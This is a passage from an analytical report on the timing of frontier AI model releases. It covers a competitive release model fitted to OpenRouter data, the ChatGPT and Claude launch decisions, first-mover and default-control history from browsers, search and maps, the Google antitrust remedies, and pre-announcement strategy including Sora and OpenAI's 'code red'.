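| Releases a year by each developer under a cartel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Releases a year by each developer under the planner | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

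The competitors never release in the same month, and every release takes the lead. They alternate because a lead is worth more than a tie. Under the estimated demand, a developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals raises its share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14%. A developer that released right after a rival could only match it. If it waits a month or two, its research advances enough for a release at the same cost to take the lead. When releases are expensive, it waits about half a year. At release costs between 1% and 3%, the calculation did not converge, because each change to one developer's release rule gave the other a reason to change its own.

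The leading developers in the OpenRouter data make about four to six releases a year, close to the pace in the game, but the timing of their releases matches less well. Anthropic led the marketplace by revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's, compared with one or two months in the game. Comparable models come out so often that a release soon after a rival's is not necessarily a response to it.

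As the planner's row shows, competing developers are estimated to release less often than the planner would at every cost for which the game can be solved, contrary to the usual worry that competition makes companies release too often. A release takes some customers from a rival, which is a gain to the developer but a loss to the rival, so competitors release more often than a cartel would. But buyers also benefit from a better model by more than the developer can charge them, and the developer ignores that extra benefit when deciding whether to release. The first effect is only about three quarters as large as the second, so on balance competitors release too rarely.

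The planner counts only the buyers' and developers' gains, not harm to anyone else, such as the victims of a fraud or cyberattack that a new model makes easier. In the table, competitors release four times a year when a release costs 0.6% of a year's market revenue, while the planner releases that often only when the cost is 4%. If each release also did harm worth roughly 3.4% of a year's market revenue, the planner would want no more releases than competition already produces. With more harm, or with the higher sensitivity to price that the researchers also tried, the planner could want fewer. No one has measured the harm per release, so the game isn't enough to determine whether the actual race is too fast.

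The game also assumes that testing costs money but takes no time. The fixed cost of a release covers evaluation and safety work, but because that work is instantaneous, a developer can never shorten its tests to get ahead of a rival. The game therefore leaves out the way in which a race is most likely to be dangerous.

The data is also limited because it comes from OpenRouter, whose customers chose a service built for switching between models. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from it, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to change models more slowly, since each has to test a new version on its own work. People who use ChatGPT or the Gemini app are absent too. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT overnight without losing users, so the old model's share disappears while the company's stays the same. The 76% in the worked example therefore describes a model sold to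 programmers, and is weak evidence about whether a consumer chatbot that launches four weeks late will lose its audience to competitors.

Finally, each developer in the game knows exactly how far along its rival is, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not know this about each other in the autumn of 2022.

### OpenAI launches early

OpenAI already had most of what it needed for a chatbot. It had demonstrated one at Microsoft's Build conference that year, but it drew almost no interest, and a much stronger model, GPT-4, was in development. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) gives the recollections of two staff members, Kim and Fedus. Some colleagues wanted to wait and launch something more polished, especially after other companies' bots had failed. Building ChatGPT on GPT-4 would also have made sense. John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release.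 He and the chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

On this account, OpenAI would have launched early even without rivals, but other accounts say rivals mattered. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, summarises a New York Times column of February 2023 as saying that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. According to the reprint in Khaleej Times, the column relied on current and former employees who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI declined to comment. The employees also described doubts before the launch, because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier.

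Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. In the version Daily Sabah carried, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

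The accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could not have built a chatbot from nothing in two weeks, but the news about Anthropic could have determined when it released an almost finished one, and with which model. Altman may have believed in early release on principle and also worried about Anthropic. Kim and Fedus's on-the-record version flatters their employer. The people who mention rivals are anonymous, but they told similar stories to different reporters three years apart. Fear of a rival probably hastened the launch, though it is much less clear by how long. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the public would have gotten ChatGPT about three and a half months later.

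OpenAI's gamble succeeded, and two months after its launch ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to the column that Willison summarises. OpenAI also benefited from following Meta, because BlenderBot's failure had shown OpenAI's staff what a disappointing chatbot looked like. ChatGPT launched before Claude and Bard but after BlenderBot, so its success doesn't prove that the first company to launch wins.

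### Anthropic holds Claude back

Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when it employed about 50 people. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes staff debating on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that if it succeeded, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots with less and less time for testing. Amodei, the chief executive, shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back. NDTV reported that he gave the same reason in a podcast in February 2026, saying Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", because Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were and the public couldn't.

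Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, analysed both decisions with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels in an October 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The brief is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it didn't follow through. They classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, a type that the sender bears in the future rather than at once. By waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic gave up customers month after month, which gave outsiders a reason to believe it wanted to avoid a race. They were more critical of OpenAI. In their view, the launch of ChatGPT appeared to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" among its competitors, and it overshadowed the signal of caution that OpenAI sent a few months later with a long document on GPT-4's risks.

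Their argument explains well why the delay is credible evidence about Anthropic's intentions. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so by giving up less. Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait, such as an unpolished product or too few staff to serve a flood of users. The statements about motive also all date from after ChatGPT's success, when restraint had become something to be proud of. But the debate Singh describes was about the consequences of success, and a company worried mainly about an unfinished product would have been discussing the chance of failure.

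Anthropic's delay failed to prevent a race. Waiting can prevent one only if the rival knows about the decision to wait and interprets it correctly. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a chatbot but did not learn, or did not believe, that Anthropic meant to keep it private. In the numerical example above, that misunderstanding is enough to start the race, because a company launches early when it *expects* its rival to. A secret product that becomes known can put as much pressure on a competitor as a public one. A public promise to wait might have done more to slow OpenAI, though OpenAI would also have learned that it could take its time and still be first.

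After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic could no longer prevent anything by holding Claude back, and it moved towards a release. It introduced Claude in March 2023, after months of private beta testing with companies including Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei has called the delay "very commercially expensive". That is hard to verify, because no one knows how Claude would have done if it had launched in the summer of 2022. Anthropic's disadvantage with the public looks permanent, since ChatGPT still has far more users than any Anthropic product. Businesses have been easier to win over. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026 and wrote that the company seemed to have gained an edge on OpenAI. This fits the OpenRouter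 data, which show that a company arriving late with a better model can still win buyers who compare models and switch. In November 2026 Anthropic priced its public share offering at $83 a share, and Singh writes that its founders have told investors they are prepared to make the same decision to delay again.

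## What earlier platform contests show about early launches and defaults

Researchers have studied many industries and found that entering a market first is a much weaker advantage than business schools taught in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the schools taught that the first company wins customers and its rivals spend years trying to catch up. ChatGPT reached the public before Claude and Bard (which Google renamed Gemini in 2024) and still has more users than either, but its early launch alone may not explain its lead.

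### How often the first company keeps its market

Much of the early evidence on launching first came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* that this average left out every pioneer that had already failed. Companies also used the label too freely, with 52% calling themselves pioneers, including direct competitors in the same market.

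Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written while each market was forming. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Old records often contradict what people later assume. In 1967 *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description most readers today would associate with McDonald's. When Xerox entered the copier business in 1959, *Business Week* counted about 30 manufacturers already in it.

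The study defined the market pioneer as the first company to sell a product in a category, and examined 36 categories in detail. It also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers' average market share is 10% when failed pioneers are counted as zero, and excluding them raises it to 19%. The choice of categories doesn't explain the pioneers' poor results. Golder and Tellis deliberately included seven categories with famous pioneers, and two of those pioneers also failed.

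Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. These averages don't mean a company should wait that long, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already done well. The right-hand column therefore omits all the followers that entered late and didn't succeed. The table shows that pioneers often lose, but not how well a typical follower does.

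Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit. Pioneers in the post-war categories led for a median of five years, and some may have earned a good return before they lost the lead. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, also object to how Golder and Tellis defined some markets. Lieberman and Montgomery count Xerox as a pioneer because it sold the first successful plain-paper copier, although other companies had sold copiers earlier. But if we define each market around its eventual winner, the winner will always count as first, and chatbots raise the same problem. OpenAI launched after Meta's BlenderBot and many older chatbots, so it is a pioneer only if the market consists of chatbots good enough for people to keep using.

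### What makes an early lead last

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that an early lead lasts only when something specific protects it. They list four possibilities:

- **Technology that rivals can't copy.** Patents, secrecy or long experience can keep a pioneer ahead, though this is hard where technology improves quickly.
- **Scarce resources.** The pioneer may take the best locations or raw materials, or become the name that customers think of first.
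- **Switching costs.** Customers may have to retrain staff, buy new equipment or give up rewards if they change supplier.
- **Network effects.** A product such as a telephone becomes more useful as more people have it, which favours whoever has the most users.

ChatGPT has some of the protection an early launch can give. It is the chatbot many people know by name, and users with a long history of conversations have a reason to stay. But rivals can copy its technology, and its answers are no less useful to someone whose friends all use Gemini. Rapid improvement also works against a pioneer. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* tested a model on 36 product categories and found that pioneers did better where buyers wanted variety and worse where they cared more about quality.

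Competitors also arrive sooner than they once did. According to a study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, a major new product introduced at the start of the twentieth century had no competitors for nearly 33 years, compared with only 3.4 years for one introduced between 1967 and 1986. Google and Anthropic both released rival chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

The best time to enter a market depends on what a company already has. In the encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage*, Lieberman (2010) explains that established companies can often wait to enter a new market until it starts to grow quickly, because they already have the distribution and marketing to reach a mass public. A start-up has neither, so going first may be its best chance. By this reasoning, OpenAI had more to gain from launching early than Google did.

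### Netscape and Internet Explorer

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and most people who went online in the next two years used it. A team at the University of Illinois had released an earlier browser, Mosaic, in 1993. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in August 1995. Many new Windows computers came with early versions of it, but these attracted little interest because Navigator was clearly better.

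Internet Explorer 3, released in August 1996, was nearly as good as Netscape's Navigator, and from then on distribution mattered much more. Microsoft gave its browser away, included it with Windows and barred computer makers from removing it. In March 1996 the internet provider AOL had agreed to make Internet Explorer its main browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Netscape's share of browser use fell from more than three quarters in January 1997 to about half by August 1998. That November AOL agreed to buy Netscape, and by 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market.

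Microsoft beat Netscape because it controlled the default, but only after it had closed most of the gap in quality. A US appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through the contracts that shut Netscape out. Microsoft later lost its lead in browsers. Firefox arrived in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, and by 2012 Chrome had more users worldwide than Internet Explorer, which still came with Windows. A sufficiently better product did overcome the default, but this took a decade and, in Chrome's case, promotion on Google's own search page.

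### Google, AltaVista and Yahoo

Google was late to search. Yahoo started in 1994 as a directory of websites sorted by its staff, the search engine AltaVista opened in December 1995, and Google was founded in September 1998. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) also lists HotBot and Lycos among the search engines Google overtook. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government's case against Google, but he agrees that Google won its market with a better product, a clean page with the ten most useful results at the top. Google ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were, while older search engines relied more on the words in the page.

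Launching early gave AltaVista almost no protection, because users could try Google by typing a different address and lost nothing by leaving. Yahoo made switching even easier in June 2000, when it chose Google to supply the search results on its own site, one of the most visited on the web. This introduced millions of people to Google, which soon overtook Yahoo.

Google won this contest on quality, but it did not rely on quality alone to keep its position. In 2005 it began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine in the Safari browser. Judge Mehta found that Google did this after it "grew concerned that Yahoo might replace Google".

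### Google+ and Facebook

Google launched its social network, Google+, by invitation in June 2011, as it had done with Gmail, and opened it to everyone in September. Facebook already had about 750 million users. Google tried to catch up by using its other products. It gave a Google+ profile to people who opened a Google account, and from November 2013 it required one to comment on YouTube videos.

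Google+'s user numbers looked healthy for a while because Google could count people who had interacted with it through another product. But in October 2018, Google disclosed that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. It announced at the same time that it would close the service to consumers after finding a security flaw, and it did so in April 2019.

Network effects decided the contest between Google+ and Facebook. People went where their friends were, and putting Google+ in front of them could not move their friends. Timing mattered because Facebook had spent years gathering those users, but Friendster and Myspace had both launched before it. Facebook overtook Myspace while most people had yet to join any social network. The advantage went to the company with the most users when growth slowed.

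Of the four contests, this one is the least like the competition between chatbots, because a chatbot user doesn't need anyone else to use the same one. Google can therefore expect default placement to help Gemini more than it helped Google+.

### Apple Maps

On 19 September 2012, Apple replaced the iPhone's map application, which ran on Google's data, with Apple Maps in a software update. The new maps put towns in the wrong place, left out railway stations and showed bridges that seemed to melt into rivers. Nine days later Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers use competitors' maps while Apple improved its own. Scott Forstall, who ran the iPhone's software, lost his job the next month.

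Google released its own iPhone app in December 2012, so anyone who disliked Apple's maps could get the old data back for free. Yet Apple said in 2015 that people used Apple Maps more than three times as often as the next most popular map service on iPhones and iPads. By then the maps had improved, and addresses in messages and emails opened in them automatically. Control of the default decided the outcome because it kept people using Apple Maps during the years Apple needed to fix it, whereas a start-up with the same product would probably have closed.

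The launch still hurt Apple. By most reports, its contract with Google had about a year left, so Apple could have waited and would have done better to do so. Default control protected Apple from the consequences of launching too early, and it would have protected Apple equally well a year later.

### What Google paid to be the default

Microsoft and Apple owned the devices on which they set the default. Google controlled some of its defaults and paid for many of the others. By 2021 it was paying $26.3 billion a year to browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). That was almost four times all its other search costs. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The brief argues one side's case, but these figures come from Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google.

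Google used other forms of pressure in some contracts. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put the Google search box on the home screen and install Chrome, which uses Google search. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to set another default search engine while still receiving its share of the revenue, and Google refused both times.

Google's contracts to be the default search engine covered about half of all US searches. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Users can change a default in the settings, but Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that they rarely do, and that many don't know a default exists. He noted that Bing received about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, against 6% nationwide. That comparison exaggerates the effect of defaults, because people who dislike Bing tend to leave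 Edge.

Defaults also helped Google improve its search engine. Each search shows which results people click on and which they ignore, and Google uses this data to rank pages. One part of its ranking system used 13 months of data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Better results brought in more users and more advertising money, some of which paid for later default contracts.

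MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google argues in its appeal that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, "sensibly chose" it for these contracts because users preferred it and it paid the most. The two sides therefore disagree about why people stay with Google. If people prefer it, the payments cost Google a lot of money and change little, but if they never think about the choice, the payments keep better or equally good competitors from getting a chance.

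### An experiment that paid people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested these explanations on American desktop users. To identify each person's default, they asked participants to search for "potato" from the browser's address bar and report which search engine answered. A browser extension then recorded which search engines participants used. Search Engine Journal describes four groups: one changed nothing, one had to choose a search engine, one was paid to make Bing the default for two days, and one was paid to use Bing for two weeks.

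When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.1% changed their default, according to MediaPost's *Would You Switch From Google To Bing For A Price*. When offered $10, 58% switched to Bing, and 33% of those who switched stayed with it. So about 19% of the people offered money ended up with Bing, roughly 17 times the share who switched when only asked to choose.

People who tried Bing came to think better of it, which suggests that many Google users had underrated it without having used it recently. Many people in the two-day group never switched back to Google once they were free to do so. The researchers attribute this to inattention, since anyone who strongly preferred Google could have switched back in a minute.

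The results support part of each side's case. Most of those who took the money still went back to Google after two weeks, so they preferred it. But in a simulation based on the results, removing switching costs, mistaken beliefs and inattention doubled Bing's small share, which would still leave Google far ahead. The experiment covered only desktop computers, while Google's share is highest on phones, where changing a default takes more effort.

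### What the US court ordered

Between the 2023 trial and the 2025 remedies hearing, chatbots became the central subject of the case. No witness at the trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing did. In his ruling of 2 September 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". He found that chatbots might become a real threat to Google, and that their makers were raising enough money to compete.

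Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, the day after the ruling, that the judge had refused the Justice Department's requests to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for defaults. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity, and its partners must be free to change the default every year. The ban on exclusive deals also covers the Gemini app, so Google can't sign the kind of exclusive contracts for its chatbot that it signed for search. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. Chatbot makers can qualify if they plan to compete with search engines.

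Mehta accepted that a payment ban could stimulate competition, but rejected it mainly because it could hurt the companies that receive the money. He said he would reconsider if competition didn't recover. Vaheesan calls the outcome a whimper, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies leave the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched.

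The bidding for defaults will probably stay lopsided because Google earns the most from each search and can therefore pay the most for them, as Mehta acknowledged. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues also raises doubt about how much data sharing would help. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users click on results from 23.5% to only 24.8%. A small search engine or a chatbot company with no search history would probably gain more from the same data than Bing, which is already large.

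Mehta entered the six-year final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February over the payments. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, while the government wants it to uphold the verdict and send the payment question back. The government argues that delay could let Google use its monopoly profits to shut out chatbots while they are still a new threat. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, but the appeals court had set no date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. The two sides are still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out the remedies, and in June he limited what Google may learn about companies that apply for its data.

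### What the European Union tried

The European Commission acted earlier, fining Google €4.34 billion in July 2018 over contracts with Android phone makers that were much like those in the American case. An EU court reduced the fine slightly in 2022 but upheld most of the decision. Google responded to the 2018 decision with a choice screen, a list of search engines from which the owner of a new phone picks a default. It made search companies bid for places on the list from 2020, then made the places free in 2021 after complaints from small companies such as DuckDuckGo.

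The Digital Markets Act, an EU law whose main duties have applied to Google since March 2024, requires choice screens for both search engines and browsers, but Google remains by far the most popular search engine in Europe. Allcott and colleagues predicted from their American experiment that choice screens would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. One explanation is that people choose the name they know, and a choice screen gives them no experience of the alternatives.

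The same law requires Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify this duty, including whether chatbot makers are entitled to the data. It also began to specify what access rival AI services must have to the Android features that Gemini uses. Gemini's position on Android phones could become weaker in Europe than elsewhere.

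### Whether chatbot users switch

The strongest evidence of switching comes from programmers on OpenRouter, where a frontier model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks. Switching among the general public is harder to measure. Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026. This shows that its early lead is not secure, but not that anyone left. If Americans typed 40% more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT would have handled as many as before. New users may have started with Gemini, and existing ChatGPT users may have added it for some tasks.

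People use chatbots and search engines side by side. Google reports more searches than ever while ChatGPT has more than a billion users, which would be unlikely if each new chatbot user gave up search. Using two chatbots is just as easy, because a person can ask the free versions of both the same question and compare the replies. Leaving a chatbot gets harder as it stores more about its user, such as past conversations, files and connections to email or a calendar. A chatbot with that information is harder to replace than a search engine.

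### Why control of defaults lets a company launch later

As soon as a product is ready, a company that controls defaults can put it in front of people already using its phone, browser or search page, while a company without them must persuade each new user to seek out its product. Launching late therefore does less harm to a company with defaults, because much of its audience will still be there. Google followed ChatGPT with a weaker product, and Gemini still reached a billion monthly users.

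Defaults also give a company time to fix a product after a poor launch, as they did for Apple Maps. Because the company will lose fewer users for its mistakes, it can be tempted to release a product too early. So controlling defaults makes waiting less risky, but doesn't ensure that a company waits. Google launched Bard before it was ready, even though its control of Android and Chrome gave it more room to delay than any start-up had.

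A company that relies on its defaults has to launch before most people have formed a habit elsewhere, because a default reaches only people who start from it. Someone who habitually opens the ChatGPT app never sees the search box where Google paid Apple to be the default. OpenAI reached a billion users without being the default search engine on any major phone, which would have been very difficult for a new search engine.

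Chatbots also differ from search engines in ways that weaken the comparison. Google could pay billions for defaults because so many searches earned advertising revenue at little extra cost. Each chatbot reply uses expensive computing, and most users pay nothing, so a company that buys a default could lose money on the users it gains until advertising or subscriptions cover the cost. The order against exclusive contracts also bars Google, for now, from the kind of deal that protected its search engine for nearly 20 years.

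A mediocre default chatbot could also keep its users longer than a mediocre maps app did, because its mistakes are harder to notice. An iPhone owner who drove to the wrong town knew that Apple Maps had failed, but a chatbot's false answer can look just like a true one. A person who doesn't check the answer has no reason to try another chatbot, unless a visibly better competitor persuades them to compare the two.

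## Responding to a rival's launch

A company whose rival has just launched something better usually has days or weeks to respond, while a new model takes months to train and test. A quick response therefore can't be a model built for the purpose. The company can change only when it releases what it already has, what it charges, or what it tells people is coming. It has six main options:

| Response | Main reason for it |
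|---|---|
| Bring a launch forward | The rival spends less time alone in the lead |
| Schedule a launch against the rival's event | Journalists and customers compare two products instead of hearing about one |
| Announce a product before it ships | Buyers may wait for it instead of choosing the rival's |
| Cut prices | The cut takes effect at once and needs no new model |
| Release a model held in reserve | The company can retake the lead within days |
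| Do nothing | The company keeps to its plans, and the rival's launch may do little harm |

Companies often combine these. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented its chatbot, and six weeks before the public could try it.

### Announcing a product before it ships

Economists first studied pre-announcement in products with network effects, such as telephones. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that an announcement can determine which of these products wins.

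Suppose ten people a month choose a messaging service and keep it for good. Each gets one point for every other user of the same service. A better service, worth an extra 30 points to each user, will open in six months. If nobody knows it is coming, the old service will have 60 users by then. The next person would get 60 points from the old service and 30 from the new one, so that person joins the old one, and so does everyone afterwards.

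If the company announces the new service after three months, and the 30 people who arrive in the next three months wait for it, the old service stops at 30 users and the new one opens with 30. The next person gets 30 points from the old service and 60 from the new. The same service, opening on the same date, wins only if the company announced it in advance. The 30 people have reason to wait only if they expect others to wait too, and if they lose fewer points by going three months without a service than the roughly 30 they gain.

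The first 30 users of the old service are worse off, because nobody else will join them. Farrell and Saloner therefore found that an early announcement could raise or lower overall welfare. This mattered in a legal argument about IBM, which the US Justice Department had accused of announcing its System/360 computers early to hurt competitors. Economists who defended such announcements said that only lies could harm competition, and that a company would rarely risk its reputation by lying. Farrell and Saloner answered that even a true announcement can harm some buyers.

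Their model left out false announcements. Later researchers studied these as vaporware, products that a company promises but delivers very late or never. In *Vaporware* (1996), Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a company that will be able to upgrade its product at date 3, 4 or 5, while buyers don't know which. If buyers are trusting enough, a company that can't deliver until date 4 or 5 promises date 3. People then buy its existing product sooner, to join a network they think is about to improve. When date 3 passes without an upgrade, the company tells the truth, but it has already won those customers. Levy compares this to cashing in a reputation, which a company can't do for long.

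Companies with strong research have more reason to be honest about upcoming products, according to the model in *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), because they are likely to have a good product next time and will want buyers to believe them. Buyers in the model choose between an existing product now and a new one later, and can't switch once they have bought. For example, a buyer might get 6 points a year from the existing product, or 12 over two years. Waiting a year for the new product brings 16 points if it is good and 10 if it is mediocre, so the buyer waits only if the company's praise for it is believable. Weaker companies exaggerate, but buyers can allow for this, so in the model they are still better off with announcements than without.

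Announcing a future product can also stop people buying the company's current one. ITPro's *What is vaporware?* describes how the founder of the Osborne Computer Corporation reportedly killed demand for its current model and bankrupted the company by talking about future ones, though later analysis suggested that other competitive factors also played a part. *Vaporware* (2008) weighs this loss against the sales an announcement takes from rivals. It finds that false announcements benefit only a company with a small market share and a much better product on the way, contrary to the common view that dominant companies gain most from them.

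The best measurement of how an early announcement affects a rival's sales comes from video discs. In September 1997 the American retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a pay-per-view disc format, nearly a year before it was ready. DVD players had gone on sale early that year, and buyers feared that film studios would split between the two formats. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) found that monthly sales of DVD players after the announcement were about 20% lower than prices, the season and the supply of films would predict. The effect was brief, and the estimate, based on 39 months of data, is only marginally significant. DVD still became the standard, and Circuit City dropped DIVX in June 1999 after investing more than $207 million in it.

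### Sora's ten months between preview and release

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. OpenAI had no video product whose sales could suffer, and Sora was far ahead of anything on the market. The 2008 study found that an early announcement benefits a company in that position. For the next ten months, only selected artists, designers and film-makers could use Sora. OpenAI released a faster version to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December (OpenAI, *Sora is here*, 2024).

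KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here, with a Turbo version to boot* reports that Chinese video generators gained international recognition before OpenAI released Sora. One of them, Kling, had 9.4 million visits in November, compared with 7.1 million for Runway, an established American service. When Sora came out, many users remarked on how much its videos looked like those of the Chinese models.

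The theory explains why the preview failed to keep buyers waiting. A video generator doesn't become more useful when more people have it, and someone who pays by the month can use Kling in June and move to Sora in December. Buyers have a reason to wait only when a purchase commits them. People who use chatbots at home rarely make such a commitment, but a business about to sign a one-year contract might well delay if it believed a better model was coming.

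OpenAI may have wanted the ten months for other reasons, such as studying misuse and making the model cheaper to run, but it still clearly showed competitors what was possible and gave them plenty of time to build their own versions. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses announcements meant to discourage rivals from entering a new market. When nobody knows how large the market is, however, rivals also learn from an announcement that another company thinks the market is worth entering.

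A week after OpenAI released Sora, Google responded by pre-announcing its own video model, Veo 2, for "early access users", but Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) found that nobody seemed to know how to get access. A missing or slipping release date while people get used to another company's product is a sign that a pre-announcement is failing. By 26 April 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn the Sora product.

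### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI may have brought a launch forward in response to Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, and this is the best-documented case of a rival having that effect. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November (Business Chief, *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google’s Gemini 3?*) and put it into Google Search and many other products the same day. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 six days earlier.

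On 1 December Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, which would take priority over advertising and AI agents. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) adds that he promised a reasoning model the following week, which he said had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days, based on the dates 9to5Mac gives.

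Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes Tom Warren of The Verge, who reported before the release that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to the 9th under pressure from competitors. The model came out two days after that date, so his source evidently knew OpenAI's plans. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release to keep improving the model.

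OpenAI's executives denied that Google's Gemini 3 had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reports that test customers, including Notion and Shopify, had been using the model for "several weeks", which means OpenAI had finished it before the code red memo. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), the executives said it was incorrect to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, since they had been working on it for "many months".

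That evidence shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 because of Gemini 3, and it could not have done so in 23 days. But it may still have released the model early because of Gemini 3, and on this point Simo and Warren's source contradict each other. Simo spoke under her own name, but admitting to a rush would have raised questions about how well OpenAI tested the model. Warren's source was anonymous, but had little obvious reason to invent a later planned date. Altman had also just told the whole company to give ChatGPT priority over everything else, and it would be odd if that had not applied to the next ChatGPT model. OpenAI probably did bring the release forward, but by less than three weeks, since the original plan was also for December.

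Ten extra days on sale brought a modest gain. If a model loses share as quickly as frontier models do on the OpenRouter marketplace, and the market stays the same size, those days are worth about a tenth of its lifetime revenue. Some of that revenue would have come from customers already paying for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's code red was due to last eight weeks and delayed advertising and shopping features that the company was counting on for revenue, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused work on the Sora app.

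GPT-5.2 brought OpenAI level with Google but not clearly ahead. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* notes that the two models tied at 62 on an independent index of coding ability. In January 2026, Altman admitted to developers that OpenAI had neglected GPT-5.2's writing while concentrating on reasoning and coding. Models released too early often score well on the tests the company was watching but draw complaints about other abilities. Altman blamed limited capacity, not the release date, but employees who wanted more time might have used it to fix such faults.

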